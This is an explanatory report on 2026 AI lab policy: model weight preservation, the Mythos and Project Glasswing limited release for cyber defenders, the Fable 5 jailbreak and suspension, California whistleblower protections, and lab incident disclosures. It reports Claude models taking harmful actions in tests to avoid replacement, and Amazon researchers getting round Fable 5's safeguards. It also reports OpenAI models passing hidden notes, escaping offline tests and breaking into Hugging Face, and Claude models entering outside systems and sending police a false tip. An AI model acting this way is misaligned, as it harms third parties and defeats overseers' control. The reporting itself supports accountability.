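In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of any models it uses significantly in its own work from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and to record any preferences the model expresses, but did not commit to acting on them.

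One of Anthropic's reasons for promising to store model weights was that models might have morally relevant interests, although it considers this highly uncertain. The model may therefore be one of the parties protected, along with staff, customers and the public. The protection is modest, because Anthropic doesn't promise to keep the model running. Storage is also cheap compared with the computing power needed to serve customers.

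People benefit from the promise too. Researchers can study old models, and users who are attached to one may see it return. Anthropic also hoped the promise would make its models safer. In tests, some Claude models had taken harmful actions to avoid being replaced, and a model that expects its weights to survive may have less reason to resist. How much this helps is unclear, since a model might object to being switched off even if its weights stay in storage.

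Preserving models can conflict with security because a thief could steal any stored model. An old model may not be worth much to a rival, but it could still help someone make a weapon. Anthropic allows exceptions to preservation in extreme cases, such as a legal requirement to delete a model. It does not mention retired models in its current Responsible Scaling Policy, so the policy does not settle whether the company would delete one it could no longer secure.

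The promise is also least certain if Anthropic goes bankrupt. The weights would be among its most valuable assets, and creditors might want to sell them to the highest bidder. Neither Anthropic's current policy nor OpenAI's compliance framework explains who would guard the weights then or make sure that the buyer could keep them safe.

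## Who gets help first when a new model could do great damage?

Locking a dangerous model away protects everyone, but giving some organisations early access lets them defend themselves before others can. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at breaking into software, and withheld it from the public. OpenAI also gives vetted security researchers tools that other users cannot have.

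### Why give defenders a head start?

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker can use, for example to read a hospital's files. An exploit is the code or method the attacker uses to do it. The same model can help a criminal find a vulnerability and help the software's maker fix it. If a lab releases such a model to everybody at once, the criminal has the easier job, because he needs only one way in, while the maker has to find the flaw, write and test a fix, and get customers to install it.

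A limited release gives some defenders time to prepare before other labs build similar models, which will probably happen within months. If the lab released the model to nobody, defenders would gain nothing from the delay.

Suppose the maker of a patient-record system gets early access to a model:

| Day | What happens | Who is safe from the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The maker starts searching its software | Nobody |
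| 10 | It finds a serious flaw and fixes its own servers | The maker, and customers whose records it stores |
| 24 | It releases the fix to all its customers | The same people, until others install the fix |
| 31 | A large hospital installs the fix | The hospital as well |
| 200 | Criminals get a similar model from another source | No change |
| 300 | A small clinic installs the fix | The clinic as well |

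The clinic leaves the fix uninstalled for 276 days, and criminals have a powerful model for the last 100 of them. The clinic may be in more danger after day 24 than before, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to see what the maker changed. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known Windows flaw, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

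Slow patching is common. Sultan (2026), in *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*, reported that Verizon found organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the detected flaws that attackers were already known to exploit.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its programme for defenders, Project Glasswing, on 7 April. By then the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could have used the flaw to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

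Anthropic's 11 outside launch partners are all based in the United States. They are the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the network supplier Cisco, Apple, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, which anyone can inspect and use and volunteers often maintain.

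On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any new partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency received access too. But Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders could not check how it had applied its criteria.

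Choosing partners by the number of people at risk makes sense when places are limited, but it favours large suppliers. A water company with 200,000 customers falls far short of the 100 million people needed to qualify. If 500 such companies used the same control software, its maker could qualify, and all 500 would benefit from the fixes. A company that wrote its own control software would not get this help.

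In a May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. Anyone who updated Firefox, whether in Kenya or California, got those fixes.

Open-source projects had more trouble keeping up. Their maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious vulnerabilities Anthropic had told them about, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed vulnerabilities. It may have missed some repairs that maintainers made without announcing them, but by its own estimate it knew of nearly 1,300 serious flaws that nobody had yet fixed, a list that would be extremely useful to anyone who stole it.

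Discoveries continued to outpace repairs. By October the programme had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). In November the security company VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record of its open-source work, only 217 of which Anthropic had marked as fixed (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). That record leaves out flaws that Microsoft, Cisco and other partners quietly fix in their own products, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), so nobody outside can tell how many flaws the whole programme has removed.

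The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic refused to release details. Anthropic has good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, which attackers could use. By industry convention, whoever finds a flaw waits 90 days before publishing its details, or about 45 days after a fix appears. But Anthropic could ask its partners how many flaws they had fixed and publish the total without helping attackers. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the programme had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

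### How large was the jump in ability?

If Mythos Preview was little better than public models, Anthropic had less reason to restrict it, and outsiders lost less by waiting for it. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills.

Epoch AI combined about 15 tests and found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software vulnerabilities, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute also reported a step up over earlier models.

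The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, the number of serious vulnerabilities made public at 21 large organisations was 262 per cent above the 2025 baseline. But these organisations were spending much more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from Mythos Preview.

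These results make the restriction easier to defend, because it kept attackers from the skill that had improved most, while defenders outside the programme could still search for flaws with public models. But those defenders missed one important advantage of Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI thought raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. This saves staff time, which small organisations can least spare.

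### The release and suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check for dangerous requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and pass them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. A week earlier, it had written that it did not have safeguards strong enough for such a release and knew of no other developer that did. It did not explain the change, though it may have been waiting for final test results.

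Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. The UK institute made some progress towards one in a short test.

Some of the safeguards also serve Anthropic. The classifiers screen for distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on Claude's answers. Blocking it slows the spread of dangerous abilities and protects Anthropic from competitors. Business customers, however, gave up some confidentiality, because Anthropic began keeping all data from these models for 30 days so it could investigate attacks.

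Three days after the release, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check people's nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the order a misunderstanding and objected to recalling a widely used product over one narrow jailbreak.

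The Commerce Department had acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration believed Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns.

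A government can reasonably stop a release before it has all the evidence, because a real bypass could do great harm while officials investigate. But this order did not fit the danger well. As written, it would have let American criminals keep using Fable 5. It also took Mythos 5 away from defenders, even though Anthropic had deliberately released that version with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards was irrelevant to it.

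Access then returned in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5, under a list he could change "at any time". Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations, while allies abroad whose cyber defences had suffered were still waiting. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it blocked harmless programming work more often too.

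Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to important new models and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). A hospital in another country could reasonably conclude that its access to a defensive tool depended on the US government as well as Anthropic.

### Trusted access at OpenAI and in biology

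OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public and gave vetted researchers and organisations a less restricted version to hunt for flaws and study malicious software. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) compares this with Anthropic's approach, which at first was to keep the whole model from the public. Since Anthropic released Fable 5, the two companies have worked in much the same way, giving ordinary users a capable model that refuses some requests and approved defenders one that refuses fewer.

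Both companies have extended the idea to biology. Alongside GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI announced a programme for vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences. In June 2026 Anthropic planned to give a few researchers access to Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards, which at the time blocked most questions in those fields.

A head start is worth less in biology than in software. A software maker can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but a new vaccine has to go through trials, factories and clinics. Trusted access in biology mainly lets honest researchers keep working while the AI lab blocks everyone else. The researchers' work could still protect the public later, for example by producing a better drug.

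### When the danger is a mathematical result

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of codes designed to withstand quantum computers, with results found by an internal Claude model. One paper describes a new quantum attack on certain mathematical problems behind such codes, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The danger in this case comes from knowledge, which a lab cannot take back after publishing it.

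The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that same month. Its members probably saw the results before publication, since reviewing such work takes time. They found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards that organisations are starting to adopt. They expected the attack to improve, but advised organisations to keep moving to codes that resist quantum computers. Without that advice, a bank might have read about the attack and delayed replacing older codes that are more vulnerable.

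Early access for selected companies would have helped less here than it did with Mythos, because a company that can fix its own software still cannot, on its own, replace a code that thousands of others use to communicate with it. Experts who could tell everyone else what to do needed early access most, and publishing their assessment gave small banks the same advice as large ones.

Governments handled another discovery more secretively. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that in the same week, US officials urged a faster switch to new encryption because of unpublished findings about cryptography now in use, though they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Withholding the details protects people while a fix is incomplete, but they have to trust the officials who have seen the evidence.

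### Should labs choose whom to defend?

With limited release, private companies that nobody elected decide which defenders get the best tools. But someone has to choose while a model is too dangerous for general use, and its developer knows the model well and can act quickly. The events of June suggest that a government might put its own country first. Anthropic has proposed that an independent body with members from companies and governments could eventually run such projects. If that body published its criteria and heard appeals, a power company denied early access would at least learn why.

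The wait could be dangerous. CyberScoop reported that three industry groups had warned that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. Even if only 200,000 needed them, the roughly 200 members in June would be one in a thousand of that total.

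Anthropic has since opened the programme further. In August it let customers on its Enterprise plan scan their own code with Mythos 5 (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). These customers receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot give the model other instructions, so a criminal would gain less from an account. Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits for open-source security. In October it introduced three levels of access for security teams (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026) and free scans for open-source projects.

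None of this would do much for the small clinic in the timeline, which writes no software to scan and already has the fix it needs. It would gain more from automatic updates or monthly visits from a technician. If labs want their head start to benefit such places, they will have to help pay for installing fixes as well as finding flaws.

Limited release also has commercial benefits. After their free credits ran out, partners were to pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million it generated. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to the model through their cloud services, and security companies such as CrowdStrike can use it to get ahead of competitors. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for a place among the partners.

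A fix works equally well whatever the lab's motive, and Anthropic presumably lost sales by keeping Mythos-class models from the general public for nine weeks. Commercial interest matters more when the lab decides whom to admit. A large bank that might spend millions on Claude is a more attractive partner than a power company in a poor country, even if an attack on the power company would hurt more people. Anthropic could reduce suspicion about its choices by publishing how many of the organisations it admitted were already customers, and how many it turned away.

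## Can staff warn the public, and are they protected if they do?

California law protects lab employees who take certain warnings to the government, but it does not clearly protect anyone who takes a warning to a newspaper. This matters to the public because, as the campaign post *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* argues, employees are often the first who can spot a danger, and may be the only ones. Outsiders usually cannot test a model before release, and may never see one that the lab uses only internally.

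An employer might dismiss an engineer for reporting a faulty safety test, or sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Guards and locked doors protect staff from attackers, but not from dismissal or lawsuits. Legal protection against these helps both the engineer and the public, because she is more likely to speak up if she can keep her job.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo stood to lose nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity he had already earned, because he would not sign a non-disparagement agreement promising never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

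That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because those laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The Verge reported that they asked companies to drop non-disparagement clauses, set up an anonymous reporting process and let staff raise concerns with the public.

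OpenAI whistleblowers also complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. In a letter to Sam Altman, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) worried that the agreements might be stopping employees from talking to regulators.

The publicity prompted some changes. OpenAI removed non-disparagement clauses from future contracts and released former employees from existing ones, except where the promise was mutual. Anthropic dropped the clauses from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce old ones against employees who raised safety concerns. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people inside AI companies, describes both changes. Both companies acted voluntarily, more than a year before California passed SB 53.

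### Who can report what under SB 53?

The California Legislature created a new right to report catastrophic risks, but only for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear how many people this includes, and a court may have to decide. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, since a theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading might include only part of the safety team.

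A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, which usually means a risk to more than 50 people. She can also report that the company has broken SB 53's rules for developers. In either case she needs "reasonable cause to believe" it, so she must have some real grounds but does not need proof. She can report to:

- the Attorney General;
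- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over her, such as her manager;
- another covered employee who has the authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

The company is not allowed to punish her for such a report or use a contract to prevent it. But parts of the list are vague. Luskin (2025) points out in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

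Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. To use it, an employee only has to believe in good faith that there is a danger or a violation. The company must update her every month on its investigation and share the reports at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except any she has accused.

The Institute for Law & AI notes that under SB 53, an employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous reporting channel but reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. The lower standard could mislead her about her protection. If she reports a hunch and the company works out who she is, she may have no claim under this part of the law. SB 53 does not expressly forbid the company from trying to identify her.

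The rules of proof favour employees more. If an employee sues, she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal, even if it was not the only reason. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. It could probably show this if it had put her on a list of 40 redundancies a month before she reported anything, but it would find this much harder if it had added her name two days after her report. The court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and the company cannot suspend that order by appealing.

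California can fine an employer that retaliates up to $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat to the employer.

### Other employees, contractors and the press

Staff who aren't covered employees have to rely mainly on an older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. It does not protect employees who report a danger that breaks no law.

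SB 53 made the older law more useful at AI labs by giving labs new legal duties. Any employee can now report that a large lab has broken its published compliance framework, concealed an incident it had to report or made a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

| Whom the employee tells | What a covered employee can report with protection | What another employee can report with protection |
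|---|---|---|
| Attorney General or a federal agency | A catastrophic danger or a violation of law | A violation of law |
| Her manager | A catastrophic danger or a violation of law | A violation of law |
| The anonymous internal channel | A catastrophic danger or a violation of law | A violation of law, if the company lets her use the channel |
| A journalist or the public | Nothing explicit | Nothing explicit |

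The last row applies even when many people are in imminent danger. SB 53 does not forbid employees from talking to the press, but it gives them no clear defence if the company then dismisses or sues them.

EU law gives more protection to staff who warn the public. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) says in an appendix for European staff that the law may protect someone who goes public after an authority failed to act in time, or who reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. An OpenAI engineer in Dublin may therefore have a defence that a colleague in San Francisco lacks.

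Labs often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour, but contractors are in a weaker position than employees. Neither California law clearly covers them. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, add that legislators cut protection for outside evaluation organisations from the bill at the last minute. If a lab ignores an evaluator's warning, a non-disclosure agreement may stop the evaluator from taking it to a regulator.

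### What labs promise their staff

Labs can offer their staff more than the law requires. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute scored labs' whistleblowing policies on 29 criteria, each out of 10. The table gives the averages and the scores on two criteria that affect public warnings.

| Lab | What the public can read | Average | Safety exceptions to gag clauses | Protection for going to the media |
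|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | 5.7 | 9 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | 5.6 | 9 | 10 |
| OpenAI | A general whistleblowing policy | 5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| Meta | A code of conduct and a harassment policy | 4.7 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | No policy | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | A code of ethics | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | No policy | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
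| DeepSeek and Z.ai | No policy | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |

The institute gave a zero wherever it found no information, so a low score may reflect secrecy more than bad treatment. Google's high score may also be unreliable, because it relies on the company's survey answers about a policy that outsiders cannot read.

Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously and choose among recipients in case they distrust one. If the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company also gives unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version leaves out too much. When Anthropic first published its reporting policy, AIWI noted that the policy did not cover all whistleblowing, since unpublished policies deal with other misconduct.

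Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. That would have helped someone in Kokotajlo's position. A former employee could call Anthropic's testing reckless without breaking a non-disparagement agreement, but a separate duty of confidentiality might still stop her from publishing the test results that would persuade people.

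OpenAI tells staff they are "always free" to report concerns to an outside authority without notifying the company first. They can also use an anonymous Integrity Line, introduced in April 2024. But the company lists media leaks as an example of misconduct, and it told the Future of Life Institute that its confidentiality clauses could limit some public disclosures, though not reports to regulators.

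OpenAI investigates intentional breaches of its AI safety policies as misconduct. For other safety concerns, compliance staff and experts check whether the right people made the decision with enough information, and may take the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation. This process may suit an honest disagreement about risk, but it gives less help to an employee who thinks the right people had all the information and still made a dangerous decision.

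In January 2026, AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* called OpenAI's whistleblowing policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. OpenAI appears to let all staff use the anonymous line, not just covered employees. But the policy does not mention the monthly updates that SB 53 requires. AIWI also warned that promises beyond the law may be unenforceable, because standard American tech contracts let employers dismiss people at will. It cited research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, though this may be partly because most people complain to their employer first.

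Retaliation is also hard to prove. The same month, OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, not for her objections. She denies the discrimination, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. SB 53 would probably not have covered her objections anyway, because they did not concern a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. In October, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) cited more recent dismissals at OpenAI as evidence against self-policing. Koch is experienced but not neutral, since he founded AIWI.

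Meta summarises its internal whistleblower policy in its code of conduct and is developing a procedure for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of its AI framework. Staff will be able to report anonymously, but all reports will eventually go to the Chief AI Officer, among others. This could deter staff from complaining about that officer's decisions.

The Future of Life Institute found Meta's policy reasonable on paper but undermined by how the company treats critics. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, wrote a critical memoir, *Careless People*. Meta claimed she had broken a non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Her case is not about AI safety, but an AI researcher at Meta could reasonably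 take it as a warning. SB 53 would not prevent a similar agreement against public criticism, because it bars only contracts that block protected reports, such as those to the government.

xAI has no public policy, but says its employees can raise imminent threats to public safety with government agencies. Mistral says it has a formal policy but has not published it. The institute found no public policy at all from DeepSeek or Z.ai.

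### An engineer with a suspicion

An invented case shows how these rules fit together. An engineer in San Francisco maintains the software that stores a large lab's test conversations. Ten days before the lab releases a new model, she notices three conversations in which the model explains how to grow and spread a dangerous bacterium. She thinks the answers could help someone kill hundreds of people, but she isn't a biologist and can't tell whether the instructions would work or whether a textbook contains the same information.

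She is probably not a covered employee, because her job is to store records, not to manage the risk of incidents. Even if she were, three conversations she cannot evaluate might not give her reasonable cause to believe in a specific danger to more than 50 people. The older law does not help her much either, since a model can be dangerous even if its developer has broken no law.

She has two better options. One is to show the conversations to a biologist on the safety team. He is very likely a covered employee, so if he agrees with her, he could report the danger himself with stronger evidence. He would have to be willing to risk his career.

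Her other option is to look for a broken promise. If the lab's compliance framework says it tests whether every new model could help with biological weapons, and her records show that nobody ran the tests, she can report this to the Attorney General. The older law protects her, and she does not have to estimate how many people might die. Staff can therefore report more at a lab that makes detailed promises than at one that makes vague ones, which gives a cautious company another reason to keep its promises vague.

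If she went to a newspaper instead, the lab could dismiss her and perhaps sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. Luskin notes that California courts also let people sue over dismissals that violate public policy. That might help her, but she would only find out after a long and expensive case.

### Are the narrow rules justified?

Critics think the Legislature protected too few people. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. Luskin considers the 50-person threshold arbitrary and fears it will discourage people with reasonable concerns. By comparison, New York's whistleblower law can cover significant harm to a single person, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

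Luskin also objects that SB 53 demands more than good faith. This objection seems weaker, since California's general whistleblower law already requires reasonable cause, a standard the institute regards as friendly to whistleblowers. But the standard is much harder for an employee to meet when she has to estimate the casualties of something that has never happened.

The best argument for narrow rules is that a warning can be dangerous. If the engineer gave a newspaper the three conversations, the article might teach thousands of readers how to get the same instructions from the model. The Legislature had a similar concern when it exempted employees' reports from the public records law. Covered employees also probably understand the risks better than most of their colleagues, so officials should receive fewer false alarms.

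Although the danger of leaks is a reason to limit what employees publish, it is not a reason to limit which of them may speak to the Attorney General in confidence. California could let any employee or contractor tell the state about a suspected catastrophic danger. Like the EU, it could also protect public warnings in limited cases. The employee would need to have already told an authority that failed to act, and the warning would have to leave out details that would help an attacker. The engineer could then tell a reporter that the lab was about to release a model without testing it for biological risks, but could not hand over the instructions.

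Wider protection would achieve little if officials could not act on the reports. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger doesn't involve breaking the law. Ganz and Koch cite an AIWI survey of frontier lab employees in which no respondent was confident that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Respondents may be more worried than their colleagues, but the unanimous result is still discouraging. The Attorney General's office has announced that it is hiring an AI expert.

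Some employees warn the public by resigning, as KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* reported in September 2026. LaCasse wrote in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that an Anthropic researcher's departure had largely motivated a bipartisan Senate safety bill. But an employee who resigns loses a salary and can no longer see what the lab does next.

On 6 July 2026, Illinois's governor signed a law modelled partly on California's SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law's whistleblower rules take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

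Federal law could widen these protections or remove them. Grassley's proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover contractors and former employees as well as current staff, and would not require a minimum number of deaths. Congress had not passed it by August 2026. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft bill that would override state AI laws. If Congress passed that bill without equivalent whistleblower protection, covered employees in California could lose their right to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

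## Did labs follow their plans when things went wrong?

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Both told the victims fairly soon after they understood what had happened, but were slow to find out. OpenAI staff saw early signs of trouble about six weeks before the main break-in, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of its incidents.

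The table gives the dates for those two cases, for a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the police, and for an older attack on OpenAI by a human hacker.

| Incident | When it happened | When the lab found out | When those affected heard from the lab | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker gets into OpenAI's internal messages | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | April 2023 (staff) | July 2024, from the press |
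| A Claude model enters an outside system | January 2026 | August 2026 | By 9 September 2026 | 9 September 2026 |
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| A Claude model sends police a false tip | July 2026 | Up to two months later | About two months later | 9 October 2026 |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

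Hugging Face is an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident began in May 2026 on OpenAI's computers, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report. Models in training, many of which were supposed to work alone and offline, started leaving notes for one another on an internal server, and some got onto the internet. An OpenAI team noticed an example of this in late May.

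On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to models taking a test of hacking skills and advised that the test could continue. By the end of 4 July the models' activity had crashed the server. OpenAI took the server offline the next day, repaired it and restarted its tests on 7 July.

The models were back on the internet a day later. Many were stuck on questions no OpenAI model had ever solved, so they looked elsewhere for the answers. They guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July, taking four private collections of code and a limited amount of other internal data.

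Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the models, and on 20 July they connected the two events and told Hugging Face. OpenAI informed the public on 21 July.

The timing after 20 July is hard to fault. Hugging Face and OpenAI could compare evidence at once, and other companies learned that AI models could carry out such an attack without human direction. Nobody was injured, so the reporting deadline in California's SB 53 probably did not apply. But OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long, because Hugging Face had already gone public and had found traces of OpenAI's server while investigating.

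The earlier decisions served OpenAI's research better than they served anyone outside. OpenAI's published incident plan lists monitoring software and employees among the sources of a first warning, and by the end of June the company had received warnings from both. The plan failed at the next step, when staff had to decide how serious the problem was. Even on 5 July, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the models' notes to one another or understand what they meant. The people on call may have assumed that the models could do no harm outside the company, rather than consciously putting research first.

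OpenAI's customers had better protection than Hugging Face because the company had not applied the safeguards in its public products to these tests. In a later experiment, it found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to attack computer systems more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had not switched on its software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. The current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

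OpenAI removed some safeguards to measure how well the models could hack, but it could have read their reasoning without spoiling that measurement. It did not notice that its models had spent three days breaking into someone else's systems until 19 July, when an alert about an attack on OpenAI's own systems exposed the problem.

The company has since changed its incident plan. It is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would help with an alert that nobody understands. On 27 June, the staff on call understood roughly what the models were doing and still thought it safe to continue, so the rule might not have helped unless that alert had been classed as severe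 under the new rules.

### Was OpenAI's disclosure mostly publicity?

OpenAI (2026) titled its first announcement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". Near the end, it encouraged other defenders to apply for access to its models. The cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*

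Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding a fuller account, and that OpenAI had promised one without giving a date. The next day, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he had asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence and to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

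On 28 July OpenAI said its models had also used accounts at four other services, logging in with details already exposed online. It promised to keep notifying the services' owners, so the account holders probably had to wait for the services to tell them.

The technical report came out on 26 August, 36 days after the first announcement. Hutchins's criticism fits the report less well, because the report revealed the decision of 27 June and the warning signs from May, neither of which would help to sell a product. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI, published an independent investigation of the models' behaviour, also on 26 August, so readers could compare it with OpenAI's version.

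### Anthropic searches its records

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own. In each, an outside partner had built a hacking exercise and told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But a mistake in the set-up had connected Claude to the internet, and it got into real organisations' systems.

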